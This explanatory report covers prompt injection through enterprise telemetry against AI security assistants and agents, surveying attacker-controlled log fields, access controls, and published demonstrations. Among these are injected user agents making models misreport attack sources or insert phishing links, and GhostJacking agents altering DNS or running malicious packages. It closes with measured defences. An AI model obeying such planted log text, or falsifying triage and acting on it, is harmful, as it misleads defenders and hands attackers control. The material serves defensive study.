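# Prompt injection and access tiers in AI security tools that read enterprise telemetry

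## How AI security tools read telemetry, and who wrote what they read

An AI security tool is a product or in-house system that uses a language model to answer questions about an organisation's security data or act on it. Most of this data is telemetry: the logs, alerts, metrics and traces that computers, networks and applications produce about their own activity. Attackers supply some of the text in it. Prompt injection is the technique of planting text that may lead the model to follow an attacker's instructions or accept a false explanation of an attack. Defenders respond partly by controlling what the model reads and writes, and partly with access tiers, which are levels of permission that determine which models, functions, data or actions are available to a user or automated agent.

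### A failed sign-in

When a company's sign-in page rejects someone's username and password, as routinely happens, the attempt leaves a record. Microsoft's reference for the sign-in logs of Entra, its identity service, lists the record's columns. The system generates some, such as the time, a result code (0 for success, any other value for failure) and a two-letter country code. Others repeat what the person or their software supplied, including the identifier given as a username and the user agent, a line of text in which a browser or other program describes itself.

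The record then goes to a security information and event management system, or SIEM. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data from across a network. The SIEM compares the data with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. For example, a rule might trigger an alert after fifty failed sign-ins from the same address, but not after one.

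Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches telemetry and responds to attacks. The team first closes or escalates each alert, a stage called tier-1 triage. The great majority of alerts do not indicate a threat that requires action, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate warns that large numbers of false positives cause "alert fatigue", in which staff miss real incidents or respond to them late. Much of the case for using a language model in the SOC rests on the volume of alerts.

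### From the question to the report

Suppose an analyst wants to know about recent failed sign-ins. With an AI security tool, the work runs through five steps.

1. The analyst asks a question in ordinary language. Google Cloud's *Generate search queries with Gemini* offers, as a sample request, all failed logins for the last three days.
2. The model turns the question into a query. Each SIEM has its own query language, and Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models*, describe the skill of writing correct queries in Microsoft's Kusto Query Language (KQL) as a bottleneck for growing security teams.
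3. The SIEM runs the query and returns the matching records, with the attempted usernames and user agents in them.
4. The tool places the records in the model's context, which is all the text a model receives for one response: its instructions, the user's question and the retrieved records.
5. The model writes a report or asks for an action. Google's assistant produces a summary of the results along with suggested actions.

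In Google's version, the analyst reviews the generated query before running it. This review catches a badly translated question but cannot catch an injection in the records, because the query has not yet retrieved them.

Commercial products add planning, logging and validation to these steps. In Security Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for security teams, a component called the orchestrator plans which data sources to consult, and a process log shows the user which capability produced the answer. CrowdStrike's *Deploying the Droids* (2024) describes a separate validation agent that checks whether retrieved information is complete and whether the answer rests on data from the company's platform. This check is useful against facts the model invents, but weaker against a false explanation that an attacker plants in a log field, because a summary that repeats it still rests on platform data.

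### Assistants, investigating agents and responding agents

Tools differ in how many of the five steps run without a person. An assistant waits for questions. Microsoft Security Copilot is a current example, and Microsoft's application card for it lists the work: summarising complex alerts, explaining suspicious scripts, translating plain language into KQL and recommending remediation. The analyst decides what to do with the answer. (Microsoft also offers agents within Security Copilot, so the categories describe ways of working more than they describe whole products.)

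An agent is a model that chooses and carries out several steps with little or no human input. Google's Triage and Investigation Agent starts from an alert instead of a question. It runs and refines its own searches, looks up addresses and file hashes in threat intelligence, and gives a verdict of true or false positive with a confidence level and an explanation. Investigations take 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most, according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. The agent is already widely used. TechInformed's *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports Google's count of more than 5 million alerts investigated.

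For customers who have opted in and hold the necessary administrator permissions, automatic investigation is on by default and starts five minutes after an alert. The supported sources include Entra sign-in logs, Okta, Windows event logs and OpenSSH, a common program for remote access. A burst of failed sign-ins that triggers a detection rule could therefore send an outsider's text to a model before any analyst has asked anything. The agent also assesses the alert's details early and ends the investigation if it rates the risk as low. A convincing false explanation in those details would probably do the most harm at this point, because the later searches that might contradict it would never run.

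CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI is an agent that can also respond, which means changing something in the organisation's systems. By default it takes no automated response actions. Customers configure which actions run on their own and which wait for approval, according to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*. CrowdStrike also reports that the tool's triage decisions match those of its own expert team more than 98% of the time, but this figure measures ordinary accuracy, not resistance to planted text.

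A customer can make an investigation trigger a response by changing a few settings. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* shows how to feed the triage agent's verdict into a playbook, a predefined sequence of response steps. In its example, the playbook isolates a computer or blocks a user after a true positive, closes the alert after a high-confidence false positive, and sends a less certain false positive to an analyst. Although the model only supplies the verdict, a wrong one could close a real alert without human review.

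### Why the model receives one stream of text

A language model receives the maker's instructions, the analyst's question and a log record as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and produces, although a person would easily tell the three apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the resulting weakness with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that an outsider types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never treats the outsider's text as part of it.

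Language models have no equivalent fix. The model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and that operation does not separate instructions from data. Developers can mark the data, or train a model to give priority to its instructions, but David C regards both as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. This is an expert's judgement about how current models work, not a proof, but it means teams should plan for some injections to succeed.

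Prompt injection is direct when the person using the model types the hostile instruction. It is indirect when an attacker tries to change what the model says or does by placing text in data it will later read. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, and the text doesn't have to be a command. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), a study of injected log entries, also counts false claims of authority and forged analyst notes as injection. Both resemble material that a SOC handles legitimately, such as a colleague's remark that an alert came from an approved test.

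A model that cannot take actions can still cause harm. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a corrupted summary or triage label can delay containment by misleading the analyst who reads it.

### Attacker-controlled fields

An attacker-controlled field is a part of a record whose content an outsider can choose. Pandey and Bhujang count user agents, web addresses, request payloads, DNS queries (lookups of domain names), attempted usernames and raw log messages among these fields. Email and process records also contain them.

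| Record | Text the attacker can choose | Why the SOC wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed sign-in | Attempted username, user agent | Shows which accounts and client programs the attempts involve |
| Web request | Address requested, user agent, request body | Often contains the attack itself |
| DNS lookup | Domain name | Can reveal data leaving the network inside lookups |
| Email | Sender, subject, attachment names | Links the messages of one phishing campaign |
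| New process on a computer | Command line | Shows what an intruder ran |

Some rows are easier for an attacker to reach than others. Anyone on the internet can attempt a sign-in or send an email, but writing a command line normally requires some foothold on a machine. Within a record, free-text fields carry most of the risk. An attacker has some choice over the source IP address, but its fixed format has no room for a sentence, and the result code comes from the identity system.

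A SOC cannot solve the problem by not logging these fields, because official guidance says to collect them. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a companion to the Australian guidance, recommends collecting failed Windows logons, inbound connections that the firewall denied, the user agents of VPN clients, web queries, command lines, and the senders, subjects and attachment names of email. The list includes refused attempts because they show an attack in progress, so an attacker's text can reach the SIEM even when the attempt is blocked.

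The attacker needs no access to the SIEM because the defender's own logging delivers the attacker's text. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who can only send traffic to a public service, with no credentials, no position inside the network and no way to alter logs after collection. One request can carry both the intrusion attempt and the text meant to explain it away. Central collection protects logs from intruders who try to alter or delete them, a benefit that the Australian Signals Directorate stresses, but it also preserves the attacker's text.

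How much of that text reaches a model intact will vary between deployments. A sign-in page may reject malformed usernames, and logging software may shorten fields or rewrite them into a standard format. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs and acknowledge that such processing could help or hinder an injection. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, catalogued the fields that reach a production SIEM intact and tested whether text in each one steers downstream agents.

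### Permissions, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

Once an injected instruction takes effect, the damage depends on the data it can reach and the actions it can trigger under the permissions in force. Organisations commonly set those permissions through role-based access control (RBAC). An administrator grants permissions to roles, such as tier-1 analyst, and assigns those roles to people or programs instead of granting permissions to each one individually.

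Under delegated access, which Microsoft calls on-behalf-of authentication, the tool queries data with its user's permissions. In Security Copilot, a user's own data access determines which plugins (connections to data and services) are available, while a role within the product controls matters such as settings. An analyst without access to the finance department's logs therefore cannot get them through the assistant.

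Delegated access keeps users from reading data beyond their own permissions, but it protects less against injected text. If a senior analyst asks a question and a returned record contains a successful injection, the model acts with the senior analyst's permissions. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using its own. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly in a SOC, this rule would prevent a tool from running another search after it had read a record of a failed sign-in, because the record's author is an anonymous outsider with no privileges.

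An agent that starts by itself may have no user whose permissions it can use. For agents in Microsoft Security Copilot, an administrator either creates a dedicated identity or lets the agent inherit the credentials of the person who configured it. Inherited credentials may well be broader than the task requires.

A model uses its permissions through tool calls, which are requests to run functions outside the model, such as querying a database or isolating a computer. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, where it influences the next request. If a search returns text written by an attacker, that text can therefore influence later searches.

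Many products now make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and the latest version dates from July 2026, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). In the documentation for Sentinel, its SIEM, Microsoft defines the host as the AI application, the server as a program that offers data or functions, and the client as the component in the host that maintains the connection between them. An analyst can connect a general-purpose host, such as the programming editor Visual Studio Code, to Sentinel's server and query security data from there. But one host can manage several connections, so log records might share a context with tools that the SOC did not choose and does not supervise. According to a glossary from Zuplo, an API company, the model decides whether to call a tool, but under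 the protocol's specification a human should be able to refuse the call.

### Where a control can act

A defender can intervene at four points between a log field and an action. First, software can remove or isolate attacker-written fields before they reach the model. Second, at the prompt stage, developers can add instructions, put markers around data, run classifiers that look for injections, or restrict the model to a fixed set of answers. Third, permissions limit which data and functions the model can use if it goes wrong. Finally, controls on the action include fixed rules about what software may do at the model's request and approval by a person.

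David C most emphasises safeguards that do not rely on a language model's judgement, because they work even when an injection succeeds. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency takes a compatible position in its Logging Reference Architecture of August 2026, summarised in Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. The agency treats AI output as derived data, separate from the authoritative record of an event, and wants human review of any action with material operational, legal or privacy consequences.

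## What injected log text has made these tools do

Once a model reads it, text that an attacker plants in telemetry can hide an attack, invent or misattribute one, put a harmful link or request into the report, or steer a tool call. The first three usually work by misleading an analyst, but a steered tool call can do harm without misleading an analyst because the agent itself carries out the action.

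| Effect | What the analyst sees | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an attack | A closed alert, a harmless summary or no analysis at all | More time before anyone responds |
| Inventing or misattributing an attack | A believable incident with the wrong source or target | A distracted SOC, and perhaps a block on an innocent machine |
| Placing a harmful link or request | A normal summary with a link to open or an address to contact | Credentials, or contact with the person handling the incident |
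| Steering a tool call | Often what looks like a completed repair | Changes to systems under the agent's permissions |

The effects can overlap. A summary that blames the wrong computer also hides the right one.

### Hiding an attack

The most direct way to hide an attack is to change the triage agent's verdict. For *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster at DEF CON 34 in August 2026, Wilson built a representative triage agent and altered one piece of evidence in each trial. A single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict. The agent's reasoning stayed coherent when this happened, so a reviewer who read only the explanation would probably have found nothing wrong.

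Wilson recommends that teams measure wrong closures before wrong escalations. A wrong escalation wastes an analyst's time, but the analyst does see the raw record. A wrong closure removes the alert from the queue, and nobody may look at it again. The poster's abstract shows that one field can be enough, but it gives no success rates.

Injected text can also make summaries leave out an attack. Slides from a 2026 Black Hat Asia talk cite a report by the security company Sygnia, which used comments in PowerShell, the Windows command language, to make summaries written for SOC analysts omit malicious log entries. The slide's example involves Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that most analysts would recognise at once in the original record.

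An attacker can also try to stop the analysis. Developers train many general-purpose models to decline requests about subjects such as weapons, so a file containing such a request may cause a model to refuse the whole task. If the surrounding software treats a refusal as "nothing found", the file passes, but if it sends refusals to a person, the attacker has drawn attention to the file.

### Inventing or misattributing an attack

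SpiderLabs, a research team at the security company LevelBlue, made models misreport where an attack came from. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three tests, each with a different unnamed model. In each test, the author gave the model a short log extract containing injected text and asked for a summary.

The first test used a log extract of a web request with injected text in the user agent. The model's summary replaced the true source address with one the author had chosen. The text had the same effect when the author moved it to the requested URL, which anyone can type into a browser. The second test put injected text in the username of a failed SSH login, and the summary again gave a false source address.

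The third test used the username and domain fields of a failed Windows logon. This time the model changed both the source address and the workstation name, so the attempt appeared to come from a computer in the payroll department. In its summary, the model also recommended that the analyst check the false address for signs of recent compromise. An attacker could use such a summary to keep the SOC investigating payroll while the real attack continued elsewhere.

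None of the summaries mentioned the change, and all of them omitted the injected text from the field that had contained it. An analyst who read only the summary would therefore have seen neither the true address nor any sign of tampering, though both were still in the original log.

These results show that the risk extends to fields an attacker cannot fill with sentences, such as the source address. The logs recorded the address correctly, but a model rewrites every value when it summarizes them, so text in one field can corrupt how it reports another. Software that copied addresses and computer names directly from the record would avoid this error.

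The tests were proofs of concept, and none used Microsoft Security Copilot. The author wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. Its two sentences described a helper that summarises logs for security analysts and did not warn about instructions inside the data. The post shows one response for each attempt and does not count failures, so it gives no success rate.

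The author reported an issue in Windows itself to Microsoft and withheld the third test until 2026. The documentation the author consulted limited usernames to 20 characters, but the Windows event log kept much longer entries in both the username and domain fields. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, the follow-up that named Microsoft, reports that the company did not judge the issue to need immediate servicing. That decision was about the length of log fields, so it doesn't show how a Microsoft assistant would handle the text.

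### Placing a harmful link or request in the report

The best-documented case in a commercial product involves Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for people who run systems on Google Cloud. Researchers at the security company Tenable reported a weakness in it to Google in December 2024. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes their five-stage demonstration in full.

1. Tenable sent a web request to a mock victim's cloud function, a small program that runs when a request arrives. The injected text was in the user agent.
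2. Google's logging service recorded the request, including the user agent.
3. The researchers, playing the victim, used Gemini to review the entry in Log Explorer, Google's log viewer. A button marked "Explain this log entry" could start the process, and so could an ordinary question about which function had run most recently.
4. Gemini put the attacker's message into its summary, with a clickable link. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*, the link led to a Google phishing page, which is a fake page designed to collect a user's credentials.
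5. The interface shortened the material that Gemini had read. The user could see the injected text only by opening a section called "Additional prompt details".

The attacker needed no account with the victim, and the victim was using the feature as intended, to explain log entries. Gemini had some protection at the time. Tenable observed that it cut off suspicious output and sometimes refused to respond when it detected an injection.

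Google confirmed the finding on 2 January 2025 and told Tenable on 5 March that it had fixed the issue. Tenable's advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rated the risk as medium and reports that log summaries no longer contain clickable links. They show the address as plain text beside the words that would have hidden it, so the user can see where it leads.

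This fix works on the output and does not depend on the model recognising an injection. It does not stop injected text from changing the wording of a summary, as in the SpiderLabs tests, because that attack needs no link.

Tenable demonstrated the phishing link but only described a more serious attack, in which injected text would tell Gemini to search for the victim's public assets or for mistakes in its access settings, and then build the findings into a link. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to query the victim's assets. The data would have left when the user opened the link, so Google's change probably makes this attack harder too. Tenable also suggested, but did not demonstrate, that attackers could send injected text to many public Google Cloud services at once, without choosing a target.

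A written request can serve the same purpose as a link. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measured how often injected log text could insert an attacker's instructions into an incident summary. Its test system used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches stored records for those most relevant to a question and passes only those to the model. The question was about sign-in anomalies and directory traversal, an attempt to read files outside a website's public folder. The attacker's text was in a user-agent field.

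The project ran the test 2,250 times on five open models under nine conditions and counted 362 successful attacks, or 16.1%. Software graded each response against predefined rules, which the report does not specify. The successes it quotes are summaries that tell the analyst to write to the attacker's email address about the incident. An analyst who complied would send the attacker details of the investigation.

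The nine conditions combined three quantities of logs with three forms of injected text: a single entry, repeated entries, and an entry disguised with security terms that matched the question. The table gives the average success rate across the five models.

| Logs in the store | Single entry | Repeated entries | Disguised entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
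| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

The overall success rate of 16.1% is a poor guide to the rate in any particular SOC, because about four-fifths of the successes came from two conditions with only ten logs. But small sets of logs are common in real work. The project's examples are quiet periods, small organisations and investigations that an analyst has filtered down to a few suspicious events. Some requests cover only a single entry, as in the Gemini case.

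The zeros have different causes. In two conditions, the search step never retrieved the injected entry, so it never reached the model. With 50 logs and a single entry, or 100 logs and a disguised one, the injected text reached the model every time but had no effect. A team testing its own tool therefore needs to record whether the injected text reached the model before concluding that the model resisted it.

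Repeating the injected text had mixed results. With 100 logs, the search step always retrieved the repeated entries but never retrieved an injected entry that appeared only once. With ten logs, repetition cut the injection's success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%. The project suggests the models may have treated the repeated text as noise.

Susceptibility also varied by model. On average across all nine conditions, injections succeeded least often against Phi-3 Mini (2.4%) and most often against Qwen 2.5 7B (26.4%). With ten logs, Qwen followed the injected text in every run that used a single injected entry or a disguised one. The project cautions against choosing a model based on these figures, since a model may score well only because it is bad at following any instructions.

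All five models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates do not apply to the larger models in current commercial tools. The project also tested only one question, one attacker's goal and one system prompt, which contained no warning about instructions in logs. The results are useful evidence of how retrieval and batch size affect an attack on an undefended tool, but much weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a commercial product.

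### Steering a tool call

An injection can do more direct damage when the model that reads a log can also change systems. At DEF CON 34, researchers from the security company Tenet presented attacks they call GhostJacking. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes three versions, aimed at agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. Cloudflare protects and delivers websites, while Datadog and Sentry collect logs and error reports for developers.

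In the Cloudflare version, the attacker sends a web request that the company's firewall blocks. Cloudflare logs the request, including its user agent, which the attacker has written to look like a security scanner's finding. Later, a developer asks an agent in Cursor, a code editor, to review and fix errors. The agent reads the log through one MCP connection and uses another to change the domain's DNS records in an attempt to resolve the false finding. The new records can send the organisation's web and email traffic to the attacker's domain.

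Tenet reported that the same attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. It also found at least 48 organisations, including six Fortune 500 companies, with a Cloudflare set-up that might be susceptible.

The Datadog and Sentry versions required an exposed token or key, which the attacker used to submit a false error report. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog tokens and nearly 2,400 Sentry keys in places such as the source code of public web pages. The false report included a supposed fix, and an agent that followed it ran a malicious software package.

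When Cursor queried Sentry about an error, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read the false report first and passed on the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. Cursor accepted the conclusion and ran the package. Once one model has summarised hostile text for another, the second may be unable to detect that an outsider wrote it. A rule to distrust raw logs would then offer little protection, because the second model never receives the raw log.

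GhostJacking targeted coding agents with permission to change settings or run commands. A SOC assistant that could only search logs could not have done either, although it might have repeated the false finding in a report. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, published by PointGuard AI, which sells AI security products, describes all the reported attacks as controlled laboratory tests.

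Summarising a log can also set off an older kind of attack. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consulting business Mandiant, describes a test in which Mandiant staff entered a malicious script into a customer's chatbot. The chatbot made the script harmless in ordinary replies, but when the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, it loaded the original script into a browser running in the background. This gave the team access to other cloud resources that the application used. The attack did not depend on the model obeying an instruction, because the injected text was code.

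### From test set-ups to a production SIEM

A test that gives a log extract directly to a model skips the collection, parsing and storage that a record goes through in a working SOC. The Gemini and Cloudflare demonstrations used commercial logging services, and in both cases enough of the user agent survived to steer the model. They do not show how much of other fields would survive, or what happens when records pass through several systems before a model reads them.

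Seymour, who works at Salesforce, studied this question across an enterprise pipeline. According to the abstract of the DEF CON 34 poster, the possible effects are suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and attacker-directed tool calls, and the study separated realistic effects from theoretical ones. The abstract does not give success rates or name the fields that reach the model intact, and no paper or slides with the results appear to be public as of early October 2026, so a SOC has to find out for itself which of its fields do. Pandey and Bhujang advise treating all raw log content as adversarial input, which is sensible in the meantime.

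### Real attacks so far

Criminals and state-aligned groups have tried prompt injection against security tools, but the public cases involve tools that inspect code. One such criminal group is UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP. In March 2026 Mandiant responded to incidents linked to the group's supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other organisations install. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, which covers a later edition of Mandiant's report, lists prompt injection against AI coding assistants and model-based security scanners among the group's techniques.

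Google Threat Intelligence Group published more about these attackers on 8 September in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), some of the attackers' malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. They probably wanted a scanner to refuse to analyse the file and miss the malicious JavaScript underneath. SecurityBrief adds that the text was in code comments, which don't affect how a program runs.

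Two days later, *GuardBreaker*, from the security company ESET, described how UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used the same trick against a target in Ukraine. The group put a request for help with a nuclear weapon into a comment in a script that installed further malware. ESET takes this as a sign that the attackers expected the target's defences to include an AI system. It describes the comment only as an attempt to stop a scanner, so the case is weaker evidence than a confirmed evasion.

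ESET also collected examples from malicious software packages. One contained an instruction to report the package as clean. Another repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the context window before the model reached the harmful code.

In March 2026, Cloudflare's threat researchers found a related attempt in customer scripts on its own platform. The scripts ran VPN and proxy services and contained thousands of lines of repeated notices, in several languages, meant to persuade AI auditors that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports follow-up tests in which similar notices lowered detection by some models. In other cases the notices raised detection, because the models treated the repetition as a sign of deception.

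These accounts are good evidence of attackers' intentions, but they contain little evidence that the attacks worked. None identifies a SOC assistant that an attacker misled through its logs, or an organisation that suffered a loss as a result. For log-reading tools, the evidence consists of demonstrations by researchers.

The lack of public cases is hard to interpret. A successful injection could leave behind only a closed alert with a plausible explanation, as in Wilson's trials, and the SOC would discover it only by checking the original records. Malicious packages are also often in public repositories, where any researcher can read them, while an organisation's logs are private. This may partly explain why several attempts against code scanners are known but none against log assistants.

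## Prompt controls: instructions, markers, filters and fixed answers

Prompt controls act on what a model reads or writes, without changing its permissions. The simplest is a warning in the model's standing instructions about text planted in logs. The instructions used in the tests by SpiderLabs and the Emerging Evaluations Project had no such warning. The table lists the main controls and how each can fail.

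| Control | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to treat records as data | The model's standing instructions | The planted text still influences the model |
| Markers around fields | The layout of the records | Text in a field imitates the layout |
| Keyword removal | The wording of the records | Different wording passes, or evidence disappears |
| Classifier | Which text reaches the model, or which text carries a warning | The planted text looks like an ordinary log entry |
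| Training to rank sources | The model itself | A false statement contains no instruction to reject |
| Fixed answers | The form of the output | The model picks the wrong permitted answer |

Most of these controls reduce the success rate of known attacks. The reduction varies with the model's task and the kind of text an attacker plants, so an average over tasks and attacks can be misleading.

### Four defence levels on the same logs

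For *Poisoning the Watchtower*, published in May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang compared several prompt controls on SOC tasks. They generated 200 synthetic log entries for each condition, of which 120 recorded an attack and 80 were benign. The attacks included SQL injection, credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on a sign-in page) and DNS tunnelling (moving data out inside domain lookups). In each malicious entry they added planted text to one attacker-controlled field, chosen at random. They used four kinds of text:

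- A direct override orders the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- A false claim of authority presents the entry as something a SOC administrator has already approved.
- Forged log structure imitates the end of a record or an analyst's finished verdict.
- Disguised text makes an instruction look like encoded data.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, then classified each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. It did so at four levels of defence:

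1. At the undefended level, the model received the fields as plain text and a one-line description of its role.
2. With markers, tags surrounded each field, and the standing instructions described the field values as untrusted data.
3. With keyword removal, software also replaced likely injection phrases before the model read the entry.
4. With fixed answers, the markers and warning stayed, and software forced the output into a template, such as one of three labels or one of three pre-written recommendations.

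The fourth level did not include the third level's keyword removal, so the levels are not cumulative. Four kinds of text, four levels and three tasks make 48 conditions.

An attack on classification succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised no action or discouraged escalation. For summaries, Pandey and Bhujang counted an attack as successful if the output accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or reached a benign conclusion that the record contradicted.

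The average attack success rate fell from 26.6% without defenses to 17.3% with markers, 13.2% with keyword removal and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages include two kinds of attack that rarely or never worked. Disguised text failed in every condition, and direct overrides never changed a classification and rarely changed anything else. Most successful attacks were of the other two kinds.

| Planted text and task | Undefended | Markers | Keyword removal | Fixed answers |
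|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, classification | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Forged structure, classification | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Forged structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Forged structure, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of the six rows above | 50.5% | 33.2% | 22.5% | 23.5% |
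| Average for all four kinds of text | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Fixed answers have the lowest overall average attack success rate, but they did no better than keyword removal against the two kinds of text that worked. The difference in the averages comes from direct overrides, the easiest attack, which still succeeded on 15% of summaries and 8% of recommendations after keyword removal, but on almost none with fixed answers. A team that chose a defence by the overall average would be choosing it for how well it stops direct overrides.

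Pandey and Bhujang put the sampling error on the main rates at about 7 to 9 percentage points in either direction. The rise from 15% to 22% in the first row could therefore be due to chance, but the rise from 15% to 33% probably is not.

The experiment tested one older model on synthetic logs, with defences that the paper calls intentionally simple. The benign entries were meant to expose any defence that labels everything malicious, but the result tables give no error rate for them. The percentages are therefore a weak guide to any current product. The differences between tasks and between kinds of text are more useful, because they show what a test of a current product should cover.

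Relying on older research can make such a test misleading. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst calibrated to earlier findings on prompt injection. It predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time without defences, but the real model never followed one in the same setting.

### Instructions and markers

Markers show where a field begins and ends, and an accompanying instruction tells the model to treat everything inside as evidence to describe, not as orders to carry out. The model receives the markers and the instruction in the same text stream as the field, and nothing outside the model enforces the boundary.

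In Pandey and Bhujang's test, markers and a warning cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on classification from 68% to 15%. On summaries, the same defence cut it only from 49% to 44%. They point out that a summary involves many more choices than a label, including which evidence to mention and how to express doubt. Planted text can influence any of these choices.

A corrupted summary is also hard to detect by its wording. Forged structure succeeded on 96% of undefended summaries, yet Pandey and Bhujang's count of summaries with an explicit benign label was zero. The model left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that searched summaries for the word "benign" would by this count have missed nearly all of them. (The one successful summary that the paper quotes does describe its entry as classified benign, so the count of explicit labels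 may be too low.)

An attacker can type text that looks like a tag. Pandey and Bhujang recommend escaping field content by default, which means that software replaces any characters with a role in the layout before building the prompt. This prevents a field from closing its own tag, but it doesn't stop an attacker from writing a plain sentence that claims an administrator's approval.

Microsoft developed a more thorough kind of marking called spotlighting, which changes the untrusted text so that every part of it looks different from an instruction. The version in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, converts documents to base64, an encoding that represents any data with a small set of ordinary characters. The model can still decode the text.

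The conversion makes documents longer, which raises the cost and can push large ones past the model's input limit. This matters for a SOC that sends logs in bulk. Spotlighting is also a preview feature that customers have to switch on. Microsoft reports that in experiments with GPT models, spotlighting cut the success rate of indirect injection from over 50% to below 2%. Those experiments did not use attacks revised to beat spotlighting. Later research, described below, tested such attacks against a related form of marking and got a very different result.

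An instruction can also forbid an action instead of describing the data. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested this kind of instruction on agents that read cloud logs and could request system commands. The benchmark has 32 attack entries, many of which imitate the repair advice in real incident reports. Shah ran each entry five times on eight models and counted how often a model's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

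When the prompt invited the agent to investigate and fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8% and GPT-4o in 52.5%. Shah then added two sentences telling the agent to report its findings and not to carry out fixes. The rate fell to 30.0% for Llama and to 1.9% or less for every other model.

That is a large effect for two sentences, but the agent can no longer make repairs. A team that wants only reports could get a firmer guarantee by giving the agent no way to run commands. The measure also leaves out false reports, so an agent that ran nothing but told an engineer to apply the attacker's fix would count as having resisted.

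### Keyword removal

A keyword filter searches each field for phrases typical of injections and replaces them with a placeholder before the model reads the record. Its advantage over an instruction is that a removed phrase cannot influence the model. In Pandey and Bhujang's results, the filter worked well against forged structure, whose success rate on summaries fell from 75% with markers alone to 27%, and on recommendations from 37% to 8%.

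Claims of authority are harder to filter because they use ordinary SOC vocabulary. Real logs and tickets name teams and mention approved tests, so a filter strict enough to remove every false claim would also remove true ones. Against false claims of authority, keyword removal did slightly worse than markers alone on both classification (22% vs. 15%) and recommendations (21% vs. 11%).

With the filter, the success rate of direct overrides on summaries also rose, from 5% to 15%. Pandey and Bhujang don't explain the increase. The filter may sometimes have removed part of the evidence along with the planted text. They counted any summary that left out the attack as a success for the attacker, so lost evidence would have raised the rate even if the model didn't obey the planted instructions.

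Removing injected text has another drawback in security work. An attempted injection is itself a sign of hostile activity, and a filter that silently replaces the text hides that sign from the model and perhaps from the analyst. Keeping the original record and flagging each replacement would prevent this.

### Fixed answers

A fixed answer format prevents some of the harms shown in earlier demonstrations. If a tool can return only one of three labels, its output cannot contain a phishing link, an attacker's email address or a false source address.

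Restricting the model to fixed answers cannot correct a judgement that the planted text has already changed. The restriction limits how the model can express its conclusion after it has processed the whole record, including the false claim. If that claim leads the model to classify an attack as an approved test, the model can still answer "benign", and the software accepts the answer as valid.

This probably explains why forged structure still succeeded on 38% of summaries with fixed answers. The model could no longer write a misleading paragraph, but it could still select a pre-written summary that leaned towards benign.

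The 33% rate for false authority on classification is harder to explain, because the rate was only 15% with the same markers but no fixed answers. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a narrow choice makes the model's deference to the false administrator more likely to tip the result towards "benign". They describe the choice as binary, although their list of labels also includes "suspicious". They did not test this explanation separately, so the result is evidence that fixed answers can make a tool more vulnerable, but weaker evidence of why.

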